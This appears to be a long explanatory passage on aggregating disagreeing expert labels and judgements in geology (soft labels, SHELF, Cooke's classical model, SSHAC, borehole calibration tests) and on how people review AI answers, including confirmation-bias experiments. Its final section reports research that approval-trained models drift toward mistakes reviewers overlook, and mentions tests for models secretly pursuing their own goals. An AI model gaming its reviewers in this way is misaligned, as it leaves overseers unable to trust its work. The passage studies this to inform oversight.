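| Soft label for each pixel | An X, with 60% on one arm and 40% on the other | The fact that nobody drew both arms |
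| Soft label for each whole interpretation | 60% left-sloping, 40% right-sloping | The exact position of each person's line |
| Separate models | Six left-sloping faults and four right-sloping ones | A single answer to act on |

Voting on each pixel could do even worse than the table suggests. If the six left-sloping lines lie a few pixels apart, every pixel might fall short of a majority, and the merged label would then show unbroken rock, which none of the ten believed. Soft labels for whole interpretations avoid this, but someone must first decide which drawings count as the same idea, as Bond and colleagues did when they sorted their 412 answers.

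### Is disagreement noise or information?

Voting and the Dawid-Skene method both treat disagreement as error around a single truth. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that persistent disagreement among experts often reflects real ambiguity instead of incompetence, so models should learn the whole spread of answers. As evidence, *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites a finding that people who judged whether one sentence follows from another kept disagreeing as researchers collected more ratings. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) notes, however, that people can also disagree about factual matters because they misread the instructions or stopped paying attention.

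Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, argues for keeping disagreement, using an example from bone marrow. To diagnose myeloma, a blood cancer, doctors need to know whether abnormal plasma cells make up at least 10% of the marrow, but plasma cells range gradually from normal to highly abnormal. Gitau argues that when two specialists differ on a borderline cell, neither is simply wrong, because they are applying slightly different versions of a standard that nobody has fully written down. Labeling the cell by majority vote leaves no record that it was borderline. A model that scores 94% against such labels matches a professional convention, which doesn't mean it is right about patients that often.

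Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that every set of reference labels reflects choices that people could have made differently. In one popular data set on mushrooms, someone labeled species of unknown edibility "poisonous", and the data no longer distinguish them from species known to be poisonous. A model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types was 74% accurate, and a new model with five broader types reached 92%, but which set of labels is better depends on the purpose of the work. Högberg and colleagues want developers to build several sets of labels for the same problem and compare the results.

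These arguments suit some geological labels better than others. The boundaries between seismic facies depend partly on the classification scheme, so two geologists can disagree and both be right. But whether a block of rock moved back up a fault has only one correct answer. Disagreement about it is still worth keeping, because it is a sign that the image does not settle the question. In 2007 only a minority gave the correct answer, so a developer who removed minority answers as noise would have removed it.

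*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical test for whether a task has one shared truth or a separate truth for each person. It uses data from four people who labeled how the sentences in 500 pairs were related, then reviewed their own and one another's labels two months later. If there is one truth, most of the variation in whether a reviewer accepts a label should come from the items, because some are hard for everyone. If each person has a separate truth, most of the variation should come from stable differences between people and from particular pairs of people who reliably accept each other's labels. The paper concludes that this task was closer to having separate truths.

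The numbers do not clearly fit the idea of separate truths. Chew and colleagues' ideal pattern for that has much more variation among the people who wrote the labels, and among pairs, than among items. They found 0.02 among label writers, 0.23 among pairs and 0.94 among items. The largest figure, 1.16, was for how readily each reviewer accepted labels, but a strict reviewer and a lenient one may still be looking for the same truth. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that stable alliances can come from shared rules of thumb, common training or unequal expertise. Geologists who all specialise in compression might accept one another's thrust-fault labels and produce such a pattern, even if a borehole could prove them wrong.

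Thorossian (2026), in *Physics-Aware Machine Learning for Seismic and Volcanic Signal Interpretation*, combines parts of both positions. Volcano observatories sort tremors into types that overlap and depend on local custom, and analysts often relabel events during an eruption. Thorossian recommends treating labels as imperfect observations, training on soft labels and reporting how often analysts agree. Thorossian also recommends adding synthetic signals to real noise so that developers know the true answer for some events.

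### Tests in specialist fields

Pathologists often disagree about Gleason patterns, the tissue structures they use to grade prostate cancer. *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* compared models trained on soft labels, which record the spread of pathologists' markings at each pixel, with models trained on the majority's marking, and reported that soft labels improved performance. The scores measured how well the models matched pathologists' markings, and some measured how well they matched the spread. The result therefore shows that soft labels help a model reproduce the range of expert opinion, but not that they help it grade cancer more correctly.

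Outside specialist fields, *Aggregating soft labels from crowd annotations improves uncertainty estimation under distribution shift* compared several ways of turning ordinary people's votes into soft labels, and tested models trained on those labels on data unlike their training data. No method was consistently best, but a simple average of the methods' labels gave the best or nearly the best accuracy on every task.

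*Effective Data Selection for Seismic Interpretation through Disagreement* (Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2024) used disagreement between two neural networks, not between people, to choose which seismic sections an expert should label next. This improved a standard overlap score by up to 12%. Testing soft labels in geology would require several specialists to label the same images, preferably synthetic ones with known answers. The CRACKS labels are unsuitable for this because only one geophysicist contributed to them.

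## Eliciting probabilities from a small panel, and testing them against boreholes

A soft label records how many experts chose each answer, but not how sure each of them was. An organiser can find that out through elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities or ranges from experts. For example, the organiser might ask a geologist for a range that has a 90% chance of containing the true depth of a layer.

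If the true depths later become known, the organiser can check the geologist's calibration, meaning how closely their stated confidence matches how often they are right. Out of 100 ranges given with 90% confidence, about 90 should contain the true depth. If only 60 do, the ranges are too narrow and the geologist is overconfident. If all 100 do, the ranges are probably wider than necessary, which makes them less useful for making decisions.

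Organisers often ask for a median and two quartiles. The true value is equally likely to fall above or below an expert's median. It has a 25% chance of falling below the lower quartile, a 25% chance of falling above the upper one, and a 50% chance of falling between them.

### SHELF: private estimates, then an agreed distribution

In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, experts first make private estimates and then work as a group towards a single distribution that they all accept. Lark, Lawley and colleagues (2015), in *Uncertainty in mapped geological boundaries held by a national geological survey*, used a slightly adapted version to estimate how far the boundaries on British Geological Survey maps might be from the real ones. Soil and plants hide most boundaries, so surveyors infer their position from slopes, springs and the few places where rock is exposed. The panel was five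 Survey geologists with more than 130 years of experience between them, according to Lawley, Barron and Lee in *Geological linework*.

The procedure had five steps:

1. **Briefing.** About two weeks ahead, the organisers sent out a document explaining probability and the six types of boundary. On the day before the main session, the panel practised by estimating the ages of delegates at a scientific congress.
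2. **Shared range.** For each type of boundary, the group agreed on the largest possible error in each direction.
3. **Private quartiles.** Each geologist imagined 100 places with that type of boundary and wrote down a median and quartiles for the errors. Thinking of 100 places was meant to stop them from relying on one memorable case.
4. **Discussion.** The organisers displayed everyone's answers as curves, without names, and the geologists explained their reasons.
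5. **Agreed distribution.** The group chose one set of quartiles, and software fitted a curve to it. The panel met again about four weeks later to confirm or change the results.

The table shows the errors the panel expected, in metres. Negative and positive numbers are errors in opposite directions.

| Boundary | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| River terrace and bedrock | −10 | −5 | 10 |
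| Sandstone and mudstone | −8 | 0 | 8 |
| Recent river sediment and older ground | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Two distinctive sedimentary rocks | −35 | −5 | 25 |
| Granite and hard rock, along a fault | −9 | 0 | 9 |
| Two kinds of glacial till | −50, −75 or −120 | 0 | 50, 75 or 120 |

The panel agreed on five of the six. For the two sedimentary rocks, four geologists began with a median of zero. The fifth began with −20 metres and argued that loose rock creeping downhill would mislead surveyors more in one direction than the other. A colleague questioned whether surveyors would use loose rock as a clue, and another replied that it depended on how detailed the survey was. The panel settled on −5 metres.

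The geologists could not agree about tills, the sediments that glaciers leave behind. One thought the two tills might meet at such a shallow angle that the boundary would be very hard to place, but the others thought this was a worst case. The two who disagreed most strongly had both mapped such sediments. The organisers recorded three separate distributions because pushing a group to agree can distort the result.

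Lark and colleagues had no measurements of the true errors, so the trial shows that geologists can follow the procedure but not that their distributions were accurate. All five geologists had worked for the organisation that made the maps, and Lark and colleagues acknowledge that the five may have been too optimistic about the maps.

### Cooke's classical model: weights from a test

In 1991, the mathematician Roger Cooke published a different approach, known as the classical model, which does not require experts to agree. Experts answer the questions the organisers care about, along with test questions, often called seed questions, to which the organisers know the answers. Experts who do better on the test questions get more weight in the combined answer.

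For each question, an expert usually gives a median, a lower limit that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and an upper limit that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Suppose geologists A and B do this for the depth of a layer at 20 boreholes whose results the organisers have held back.

| Where the true depth fell | Expected | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the lower limit | 1 | 1 | 4 |
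| Between the lower limit and the median | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Between the median and the upper limit | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Above the upper limit | 1 | 1 | 4 |

A's limits contain the truth 18 times out of 20, as they should. B's contain it only 12 times. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance:

calibration = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ))

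Here N is the number of test questions, pᵢ is the share of true values that should fall in band i, and sᵢ is the share that did. χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom, which statisticians use to judge how far counts differ from their expected values by chance. The sum is 0.22 for A and 12.4 for B, giving calibration scores of 0.97 and 0.006.

An expert could get a good calibration score with very wide limits, so Cooke's model also rewards narrow ones. The organisers set an overall range that covers every expert's answers and the truth, with some margin. The information score is then

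information = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the share of the overall range that band i covers. If that range is 0 to 100 metres, and A answers 20, 50 and 80 while B answers 40, 50 and 60, A scores 0.23 and B scores 1.15. The organisers average these scores over the questions. For simplicity, suppose the averages are also 0.23 and 1.15.

| | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
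| A | 0.97 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 97% |
| B | 0.006 | 1.15 | 0.007 | 3% |

If A then gives a 30% chance that the layer at a new site is deeper than 60 metres, and B gives 5%, the combined probability is 0.97 × 30% + 0.03 × 5%, or about 29%. A gets most of the weight because A's calibration score is about 160 times B's, while B's information score is only five times A's. Calibration usually decides the weights because it varies much more between experts than information does. Organisers can set a minimum calibration score, and with a minimum of 0.05, B would get no weight.

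Willy Aspinall, a specialist in volcanic risk, used Cooke's method on the Caribbean island of Montserrat after the Soufrière Hills volcano began erupting in 1995. Officials needed to know how dangerous different parts of the island were, and the scientists watching the volcano sometimes disagreed. Combining the scientists' weighted answers gave officials one set of probabilities without requiring the scientists to agree. Volcanology has since become one of the main fields that use the method. In a database of about 67,000 expert judgements from earlier studies, more than 40% came from work on volcanoes and dams.

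Test questions can be hard to find. Lark and colleagues chose SHELF mainly because Cooke's method would have required many independent measurements of boundary errors for each type of boundary. The Survey was asking the geologists partly because such measurements were hard to get.

### SSHAC: representing the whole field

In the 1980s, two large studies estimated earthquake hazard at nuclear power plants in the central and eastern United States. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory carried out one for the government regulator, and the Electric Power Research Institute did the other for the power industry. Both relied on panels of experts, and their estimates were very different for many of the same sites. The regulator, the Department of Energy and the industry institute then sponsored a project to find a better method. The resulting method is named after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis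 Committee (SSHAC).

*Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998) summarises the committee's advice. It concludes that hazard studies commonly differed more because of how people ran them than because of technical disagreements. Experts in earlier studies had met too little and had been unsure whether to defend their own models or judge everyone's. Sponsors had also fixed the rules for combining answers in advance.

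SSHAC treats the panel as a small sample of a larger scientific community. The aim is to represent the "center, body, and range" of views that informed specialists would hold if they all studied the problem. The center is roughly where the best-supported estimates are, the body is where most of the probability lies, and the range includes less likely views that still deserve some weight. The regulator's 2012 guidance changed the aim to representing technically defensible interpretations, which puts more emphasis on evidence and less on what the community believes.

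A full study includes several workshops, with individual interviews before and after each one. A small team, usually two or three people, leads the discussions and takes final responsibility for the combined result. Experts act as evaluators, assessing all the available models, including ones they dislike. The team may ask someone to argue for a particular model, but only to explain it to the others. A listener counts as having understood an argument only after explaining it back to the person who made it. Each expert gives a personal assessment, then assesses what the whole informed community thinks.

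If one geologist is sure that a fault is active and another is sure that it isn't, they can still agree that informed colleagues are split about 60 to 40. Budnitz and colleagues say that groups reach this kind of agreement far more easily than agreement on the science itself.

The approach also helps with experts whose views are extreme and poorly supported. In one earlier study, an expert was certain that the whole north-eastern United States would have earthquakes of intensity XII, the highest level on the Modified Mercalli scale, meaning total destruction. On a panel of five with equal weights, that view would get 20% of the weight. If the panel agrees that only one specialist in a hundred would hold it, the team can reduce its weight to 1%.

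Equal weights make sense only if the experts are equally informed and either independent or equally dependent on one another. Because people with similar training are rarely independent, SSHAC tries to give everyone the same data and make sure they understand the same arguments. This removes some of the benefit of independent errors that jury theorems describe, but it produces a panel that has considered all the evidence.

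A faithful summary of a community's views includes its mistakes. For the 2007 seismic image, such a summary of the classifiable answers would put more weight on thrusting than on inversion, which was the true history.

### When agreement comes from the group

Experts who discuss their answers can correct one another's mistakes or spread them. Baddeley, Curtis and Wood, in *An introduction to prior information derived from probabilistic judgements*, review evidence on herding, which happens when people move towards others' opinions. Herding can be sensible for each person, who may have good reason to think that colleagues know more. But if the first geologist to speak is wrong and the next three defer, the panel appears to have four independent opinions when it has only one.

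Debbie Polson and Andrew Curtis looked for herding in an experiment published in 2010. Experts gave probabilities that certain features existed in an underground reservoir, discussed them, and revised them while the researchers tracked the changes. Bond reports that the experiment demonstrated herding, and compares gathering around an influential person to joining a bandwagon. Polson and Curtis distinguished herding from genuine consensus, in which people change their minds for reasons they accept.

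Lark and colleagues believe that their panel reached genuine consensus. They point out that the geologist who persuaded the others about loose rock got only part of the proposed change, since the median moved to −5 metres rather than −20. The panel therefore did not simply give in to one person, but four people who partly deferred to a confident colleague would produce the same compromise. To tell the difference, someone would have to check whether the new estimate was closer to the truth.

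Agreement within one panel may be weak evidence that its estimate is right. In a 1999 study by Phillips, described by Baddeley and colleagues, two groups of experts estimated how quickly steel drums of nuclear waste would corrode in a sealed underground bunker. At first, the individual experts' medians within each group spanned a factor of about a thousand. Each group then reached a consensus through discussion, but the two consensus medians also differed by a factor of about a thousand. The groups had started with different assumptions about how alkaline the outside of the drums would be. The assumed alkalinity differed only threefold, but one group thought this was enough to speed up the corrosion.

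Anyone who had hired only one of these groups would have received an agreed answer, with no sign that the other group had reached a different one. Running two separate panels is expensive, but it can expose an assumption that everyone on one panel shares. A cheaper precaution is to write down the assumptions before anyone gives a number.

Another precaution is to let people change their answers privately. Slides from a talk by the risk researcher Mark Burgman (i2Insights, 2026) describe a procedure in which experts make initial estimates, discuss why they differ, and then give confidential final estimates. Nobody has to disagree with a senior colleague in public or defend an earlier number. But a private estimate can reflect herding if someone's status swayed the expert during the discussion.

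### Thirty notional boreholes

In 2019, Randle, Bond and colleagues compared experts' distributions with measured errors in three British cities (*Uncertainty in geological interpretations*). None of the geological trials described so far did this. The researchers knew of no earlier study in the Earth sciences that had tested how well elicitation measures uncertainty.

All the experts worked in the British Geological Survey's modelling teams. Six considered the base of the London Clay, a fairly regular layer of marine sediment. Panels of four considered the rockhead, the top of the solid rock, beneath Glasgow and Manchester. In both cities, ice and meltwater had worn it into an uneven surface before sediment covered it.

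Each panel saw vertical sections through the ground, showing real boreholes and a line where an imaginary one would go. The experts estimated how far the true surface might lie above or below an earlier interpretation. They followed the SHELF steps: they agreed on the lowest and highest possible positions, privately wrote down a median and quartiles, and then discussed these until they agreed. There were 30 imaginary boreholes, eight in London and 11 in each of the other cities.

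The team compared the results with errors from earlier experiments, in which geologists had drawn sections without seeing some of the boreholes. The London data came from an experiment with 28 geologists, reported in *Interpretative modelling of a geological cross section from boreholes* (Lark, Thorpe and colleagues, 2014). Researchers had measured the gap between each drawing and the withheld boreholes, then used these gaps to predict the typical error at other places. In London, the expected error depended on the distance to the nearest borehole. In Glasgow, it depended on the depth of the rock and the position along the section. In Manchester, the team found no such pattern across 149 withheld boreholes, so it used the same distribution of errors for all 11 places.

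| City | Panel's range too narrow | About right | Too wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Glasgow | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Manchester | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 11 | 6 |

The panels were about right in 11 of 30 cases. Overall, they were overconfident more often than underconfident, as Baddeley and colleagues would expect from most expert elicitations, but the London panel was usually underconfident.

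Some of the misjudgements were large. The next table compares the panel's interquartile range with that of the measured errors. The last column gives the estimated percentage of errors that would fall within the panel's range if errors follow the bell-shaped curve that Randle and colleagues used. A well-judged range would contain 50%.

| Notional borehole | Panel's range (metres) | Range from measured errors (metres) | Errors within the panel's range |
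|---|---|---|---|
| London 6 | −6 to 6 | −2.2 to 2.3 | 93% |
| Glasgow 9 | −6 to 1 | −8.3 to 8.3 | 22% |
| Manchester 9 | −0.75 to −0.2 | −1.8 to 1.8 | 8% |
| Manchester 11 | −2 to 2.5 | −1.8 to 1.8 | 60% |

An engineer who relied on the panel's range for Manchester 9 would expect about an even chance of finding the rock within a band about half a metre thick. Based on the measured errors, the chance would be about one in twelve.

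The comparison is limited because the measured errors describe places that share a few features, so they do not give the true depth at each of the 30 places. An expert who noticed something helpful on a section could reasonably give a narrower range than average. This matters most in Manchester, where a single distribution covered every place. But an expert with good local knowledge should also recognise that some places are harder than average and give wider ranges there. None of the 11 Manchester ranges was too wide, which suggests that the panel was overconfident in general.

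The difference between cities is also hard to interpret. The panel members differed as well as the geology, and the London experts complained that the marks on the scale were too far apart for such a regular layer. The organisers used closer marks in Glasgow and Manchester. If people tended to choose values near the marks, the coarse scale could have widened some of the London ranges.

### Places with two possible answers

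In four of the 30 cases, the experts thought the rock was likely to be at one of two depths but unlikely to be halfway between them. Two of these were in Glasgow, close to what the panel believed was a steep-sided valley carved by glacial meltwater. A borehole there would probably reach either the valley floor or the higher ground outside, because the steep side covered so little area. The other two were in Manchester, where one borehole might have reached either a rock bench or a channel, and the other was near what seemed to be a filled-in quarry.

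The SHELF options the team used allowed only distributions with a single peak. That peak, like an average of two incompatible ideas, could fall at a depth where nobody expects to find the top of the rock. The Manchester panel could not agree on a single distribution for the bench or channel and left two alternatives.

A panel can avoid the problem by judging the concepts first. The experts would give a probability that the valley is there, then a range of depths if it is and another if it isn't. The combined distribution is

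P(depth) = P(valley) × P(depth | valley) + P(no valley) × P(depth | no valley)

This keeps both peaks and shows which part of the disagreement is about the landscape's history and which is about depth. It works only if somebody has thought of the valley. If everyone on a panel overlooks a possibility, they give it no probability and may be confident in a range that is wrong.

Two other Glasgow cases show how easily experts can anchor on the data available to them. After the session, the organisers revealed that notional boreholes 10 and 11 were in the same area, but that the panel had judged them using data from different real boreholes. The panel's median had been six metres above the earlier interpretation in one case and six metres below it in the other. The experts were surprised, and said that the distribution for borehole 10 had reflected what they thought but that they had underestimated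 the uncertainty.

### Why experienced geologists misjudged their errors

Randle and colleagues consider two explanations. The procedure may have failed to draw out what the experts thought, or it may have worked and the experts' sense of uncertainty was wrong.

The experts gave little support to the first explanation. They mainly complained that they would normally have more data, such as detailed borehole logs and a three-dimensional view. But the geologists who produced the measured errors had worked with almost the same information, plus a simplified geological map, so a lack of data should have affected both sides of the comparison.

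The paper gives more weight to a lack of feedback as an explanation. Kahneman and Klein describe feedback as one of the conditions for skilled intuition. Doctors and engineers often find out whether they were right, but geologists who draw underground sections rarely see a whole section tested.

Experience in the oil industry fits this explanation. Ivanhoe (1986), in *Limitations of Geological Consensus Estimates of Undiscovered Petroleum Resources*, observed that experts were more cautious about areas where they had been "humbled by dry holes" and more optimistic about areas where they had no direct experience. Feedback may have corrected them, although losing money on dry wells could also make people too cautious. Missing feedback is a better explanation for experts' poor calibration than for the direction of their errors, since one panel was too cautious and two were too confident.

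Randle and colleagues suggest holding back part of the data whenever a geologist makes a model. The geologist would draw a first version, compare it with the withheld boreholes, and then use all the data to draw the final version. This would measure the uncertainty and train the geologist. But the geologist would have to do much of the work twice, and might become anchored to the first version.

The experts said talking to colleagues had improved their understanding of the geology. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the team did not check the ranges from before and after the discussion against the measured errors. Randle and colleagues propose that test as a next step, and still recommend elicitation as a way to reveal different geological ideas.

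### Do test scores make better weights?

The SHELF panels had no test questions, so the experiment does not show how Cooke's method would have performed. Supporters of the method have tested it mostly with studies from other fields. The obvious test is to compare performance weights, which depend on test scores, with equal weights, which average everyone's distributions. Scoring both on the questions that set the weights would favour performance weights, because those weights already reflect how well each expert answered them.

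Cross-validation avoids this by using some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to score the results, then repeating with different splits. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke reported results for 33 studies. When they set the weights with 80% of the questions, performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this strong would occur about one time in a thousand.

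Whether performance weighting is better than equal weighting depends on the measure. Colson and Cooke multiplied a calibration score by an information score, as the classical model does. The performance-weighted distributions were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration score was about a quarter lower. A user who needs a precise estimate might accept the lower calibration, but one who mainly wants to avoid overconfidence might prefer equal weights.

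Critics have questioned both the validation of performance weights and the idea of weighting experts unequally. In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen removed one test question at a time, scored the performance weights on the removed question, and found no clear advantage for them. Cooke replied that this test was biased against performance weights, because removing a question raises the weight of experts who answered it badly. In 2015 the psychologists Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argued that unequal weights were unlikely to bring much benefit, because questions that measure the relevant expertise are so hard to write.

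The results of small tests also depend a good deal on chance. Suppose an expert's 90% ranges contain the truth only 80% of the time. On ten questions, that expert has a 38% chance of getting at least nine right and looking well calibrated. An expert whose 90% ranges do contain the truth 90% of the time has a 7% chance of missing three or more and looking overconfident.

Calibration measured on boreholes in one British city may not apply in another. An organiser who tested the experts in London would sensibly have narrowed their ranges. The same correction in Glasgow or Manchester would usually have made the ranges worse. The panels were different, so this doesn't prove that one person's calibration changes from place to place, but it is a reason to choose test questions from rock similar to the rock of interest. This is easiest where there are many boreholes, and there organisers could measure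 the errors directly instead.

Performance weighting only changes how much each panel member's answer counts. If all the experts give narrow ranges around the same wrong depth, no set of weights can move the combined answer far. The test would still be useful because the organiser would learn that the whole panel was overconfident.

### A protocol for judging AI outputs

Elicitation has begun to appear in AI evaluation. In a 2025 pilot study by Malcolm Murray and colleagues, experts used results from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges for AI models, to estimate probabilities in a scenario of harm. The study aimed to turn a benchmark score, which measures ability, into an estimate of risk. The experts were not judging whether a particular AI output was correct, and nobody could score their estimates because the scenario was hypothetical. Using the geological evidence to design a protocol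 for checking outputs is therefore an inference.

Suppose a company wants to know how far to trust a model's map of a rock layer's depth across a survey. It could ask a panel how far the true layer might lie above or below the model's line at certain points. A borehole could check the answers, which it could not do if the question were "Is this a good map?" Lawley and colleagues found that scenarios needed precise scripts, and that experts took time to switch from solving the mapping problem to describing their uncertainty. Wilson and colleagues report that geoscientists can respond differently to a chance of success and the equivalent chance of failure, so the company could ask for both and check that they add up to 100%.

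Some of the points should be at boreholes whose results are new to both the model and the panel. If the company mixes these with the other points, it can score each expert's calibration and measure the model's errors on the same points. It should choose boreholes in several kinds of rock, because the results differed so much between the three cities.

Each expert would first write down which geological histories are possible at a point, with a probability for each, and then give a range of errors for each history. The panel would discuss the reasons for any large differences, and each expert would then give a confidential final answer. The company would keep all the answers alongside the combined one, since answers clustered around two different values may matter more to a decision than their average. It would be reasonable to weight the experts equally until there were enough test results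 to justify different weights.

The trial by Lark and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much expert time a panel needs. The first boundary went slowly, but the next four took an average of 27 minutes each. With five experts, that is about two and a quarter expert hours per question, not counting the two facilitators, the briefing, the practice session and the final meeting. At that rate, judging 100 outputs would take about 225 expert hours, or six working weeks for one person. The geophysicist who marked faults for the North Sea data set was expected to spend about half a minute on each section, so a panel would use roughly 270 times as much expert time per item.

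Test questions would add less time, because experts answer them alone. If each question took three minutes, 20 would take each expert an hour, and the company could use the results for many later outputs. A full SSHAC study can take several years and cost millions of dollars, which may be reasonable for a nuclear power plant but not for routine checks of a model.

A company could save effort by asking about types of output, much as the Survey's panel imagined 100 places for each type of boundary. For example, one distribution might cover every fault the model draws in a noisy area. But the panel's members thought a distribution for a general type might not suit individual cases, and they wanted future sessions to deal with particular rocks in particular regions.

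## What changes when a specialist reviews an AI's answer

A geologist reviewing a model's fault map only has to decide whether to accept its interpretation, rather than come up with one from the bare seismic image. Reviewing is quicker, and some mistakes stand out, such as a fault drawn straight through an unbroken layer. But interpreters often anchor to their own first ideas about a seismic image, and a reviewer could anchor to the model's interpretation in the same way. The map also leaves out any alternatives. Any explanation a language model writes to go with the map will probably read well whether or not it is right.

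A reviewer can also make a good model's answers worse. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and a reviewer can overturn any answer. Then

accuracy after review = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

where a is the share of questions the model gets right, f is the share of its right answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns, and c is the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects. Review improves on the model only if c/f is greater than a/(1 − a). If the model is right 75% of the time, the reviewer must overturn wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which they overturn right ones. If the model is right 95% of the time, the rate must be more than 19 times as high. A reviewer who approves everything does exactly as well as the model.

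### What happened when people checked a model's answers

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could improve on a model they knew was usually but not always right. The two-choice questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The participants were not specialists, and the team chose questions that participants would find hard to answer unaided. A longer version, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), gives the full designs of both experiments.

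In one experiment, 192 people each answered four questions. For each one, they made a first guess, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and then gave a final answer. Before the discussion, half of them also read two arguments by the model, one for each possible answer. The team chose each person's questions so that the model, when asked directly, answered exactly three of the four correctly.

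The participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's direct answers. Each participant had one question that the model got wrong, and they answered 72 of these 192 questions (38%) correctly. Their overall score implies that they missed about 18% of the questions the model got right. They were therefore about twice as likely to depart from a wrong answer as from a right one. To match the model's accuracy, they needed to be three times as likely.

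Some of the 72 successes did not come from good checking. In 20 cases, the model switched to supporting the correct answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. The other 12 were mostly accidents, such as giving the opposite answer to the one intended. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would not work against a model whose mistakes are consistent with one another.

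People who read arguments for both answers scored 73%, which was not significantly better than the 69% scored by those who didn't. However, the arguments made people less inclined to follow the model. Someone who began at 50% would typically have ended up about 75% confident in the model's answer after reading both arguments, and about 83% confident without them. People who read both arguments were significantly more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong, but the team had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. Their probability estimates were also further from the truth on average, because they had more doubts about an answer that was usually right.

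### Why research made people surer of wrong answers

The other experiment gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each worked through 48 questions. For each question, they gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer, gave a new estimate, researched online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

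The list did not help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. For each of the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, the team asked a specialist which of the suggested points would help a non-specialist find the right answer. On average, the specialists picked only 39% of the points.

After their online research, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. Many participants said they had found nothing that contradicted the model and took this as a sign that it was right. One wrote of a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided." Offering the last 39 people a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not remove the effect.

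Finding no mistakes can be a good reason to feel more confident, but only if the search would probably have found one. Suppose 100 reviewers each think a wrong answer is 75% likely to be right. Their research has a 20% chance of exposing a wrong answer and never casts doubt on a right one. The 80 who find nothing should become only slightly more confident, at 79%, while the 20 who find the mistake should drop to zero. Average confidence across all 100 should fall to 63%. In the experiment, average confidence in wrong answers rose, which suggests that people gave too much weight to finding nothing. But there were only 12 wrong answers, so it is also possible that online sources on those questions happened to be misleading.

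The team also recruited ten people who researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers. They were right 73% of the time, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and another two scored only 50% and 58%. Seeing the model's answers may have held the best researchers back, but ten people are too few to show this.

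### Earlier evidence that people and models do better together

These results are less encouraging than those of an influential 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked to a language model did better on hard questions than either people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and examined 399 conversations about factual questions. People who reached the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who reached the wrong one, and the most accurate people had sent none.

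Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This can improve accuracy even if nobody spots a mistake. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 out of 100 yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest, scoring about 65. The model gets 60% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. If the person answers the 30 and accepts the model's answers to the other 70, they score 30 + 42 = 72, better than either alone. The advantage over the model alone disappears once the model correctly answers every question the person knows.

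The transcripts do not prove that people used this strategy. Harder questions would lead to longer conversations and more wrong answers even if cross-examination helped. The strategy also cannot explain the gains on another of Bowman's tasks, which used questions about long stories that people had no time to read. On that task, conversation length was unrelated to accuracy.

Specialists know more than the people in these experiments, and Recchia and colleagues say that the bias they found may not extend to expert judges. A geologist would know better what evidence would count against a model's map. But expertise doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rosbach and colleagues that observed confirmation bias when AI became part of pathology work. In geology, the framing experiment with 761 people came close to testing how people review interpretations,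 but the interpretations did not come from an AI, and the researchers measured confidence instead of accuracy.

Several interpretations can fit the same data, as they did for Macrae's North Sea image. When that happens, a specialist who checks a map carefully and finds no mistakes still has only weak evidence that the map is correct.

### Mistakes that reviewers are likely to miss

Bowkis and colleagues argue that training a model on human approval changes the mix of mistakes in the AI safety research it produces. The model learns to avoid mistakes that reviewers notice, because those lose approval, but the training doesn't penalize mistakes that reviewers overlook. Later reviewers therefore face a higher proportion of mistakes that people are bad at spotting.

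Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes, 60 obvious and 40 subtle. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, or 58 mistakes. If training removes exactly those 58, 6 obvious and 36 subtle mistakes remain. Reviewers who catch each kind at the same rates as before would now catch only about 9 of the 42, or 21%. The model has improved, but the reviewers' approval has become a poorer guide to whether an answer is right.

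Bowkis and colleagues add that AI mistakes may not look like human ones. For example, an AI agent writing a test for whether another model is secretly pursuing its own goals might name the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the other model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it. Bowkis and colleagues also expect the outputs of AI agents to share more mistakes than the work of different people, because the agents often have the same training data and even the same weights, the numbers inside a model that determine its behaviour. Reviewers may also have to rush because AI agents can produce so much work.

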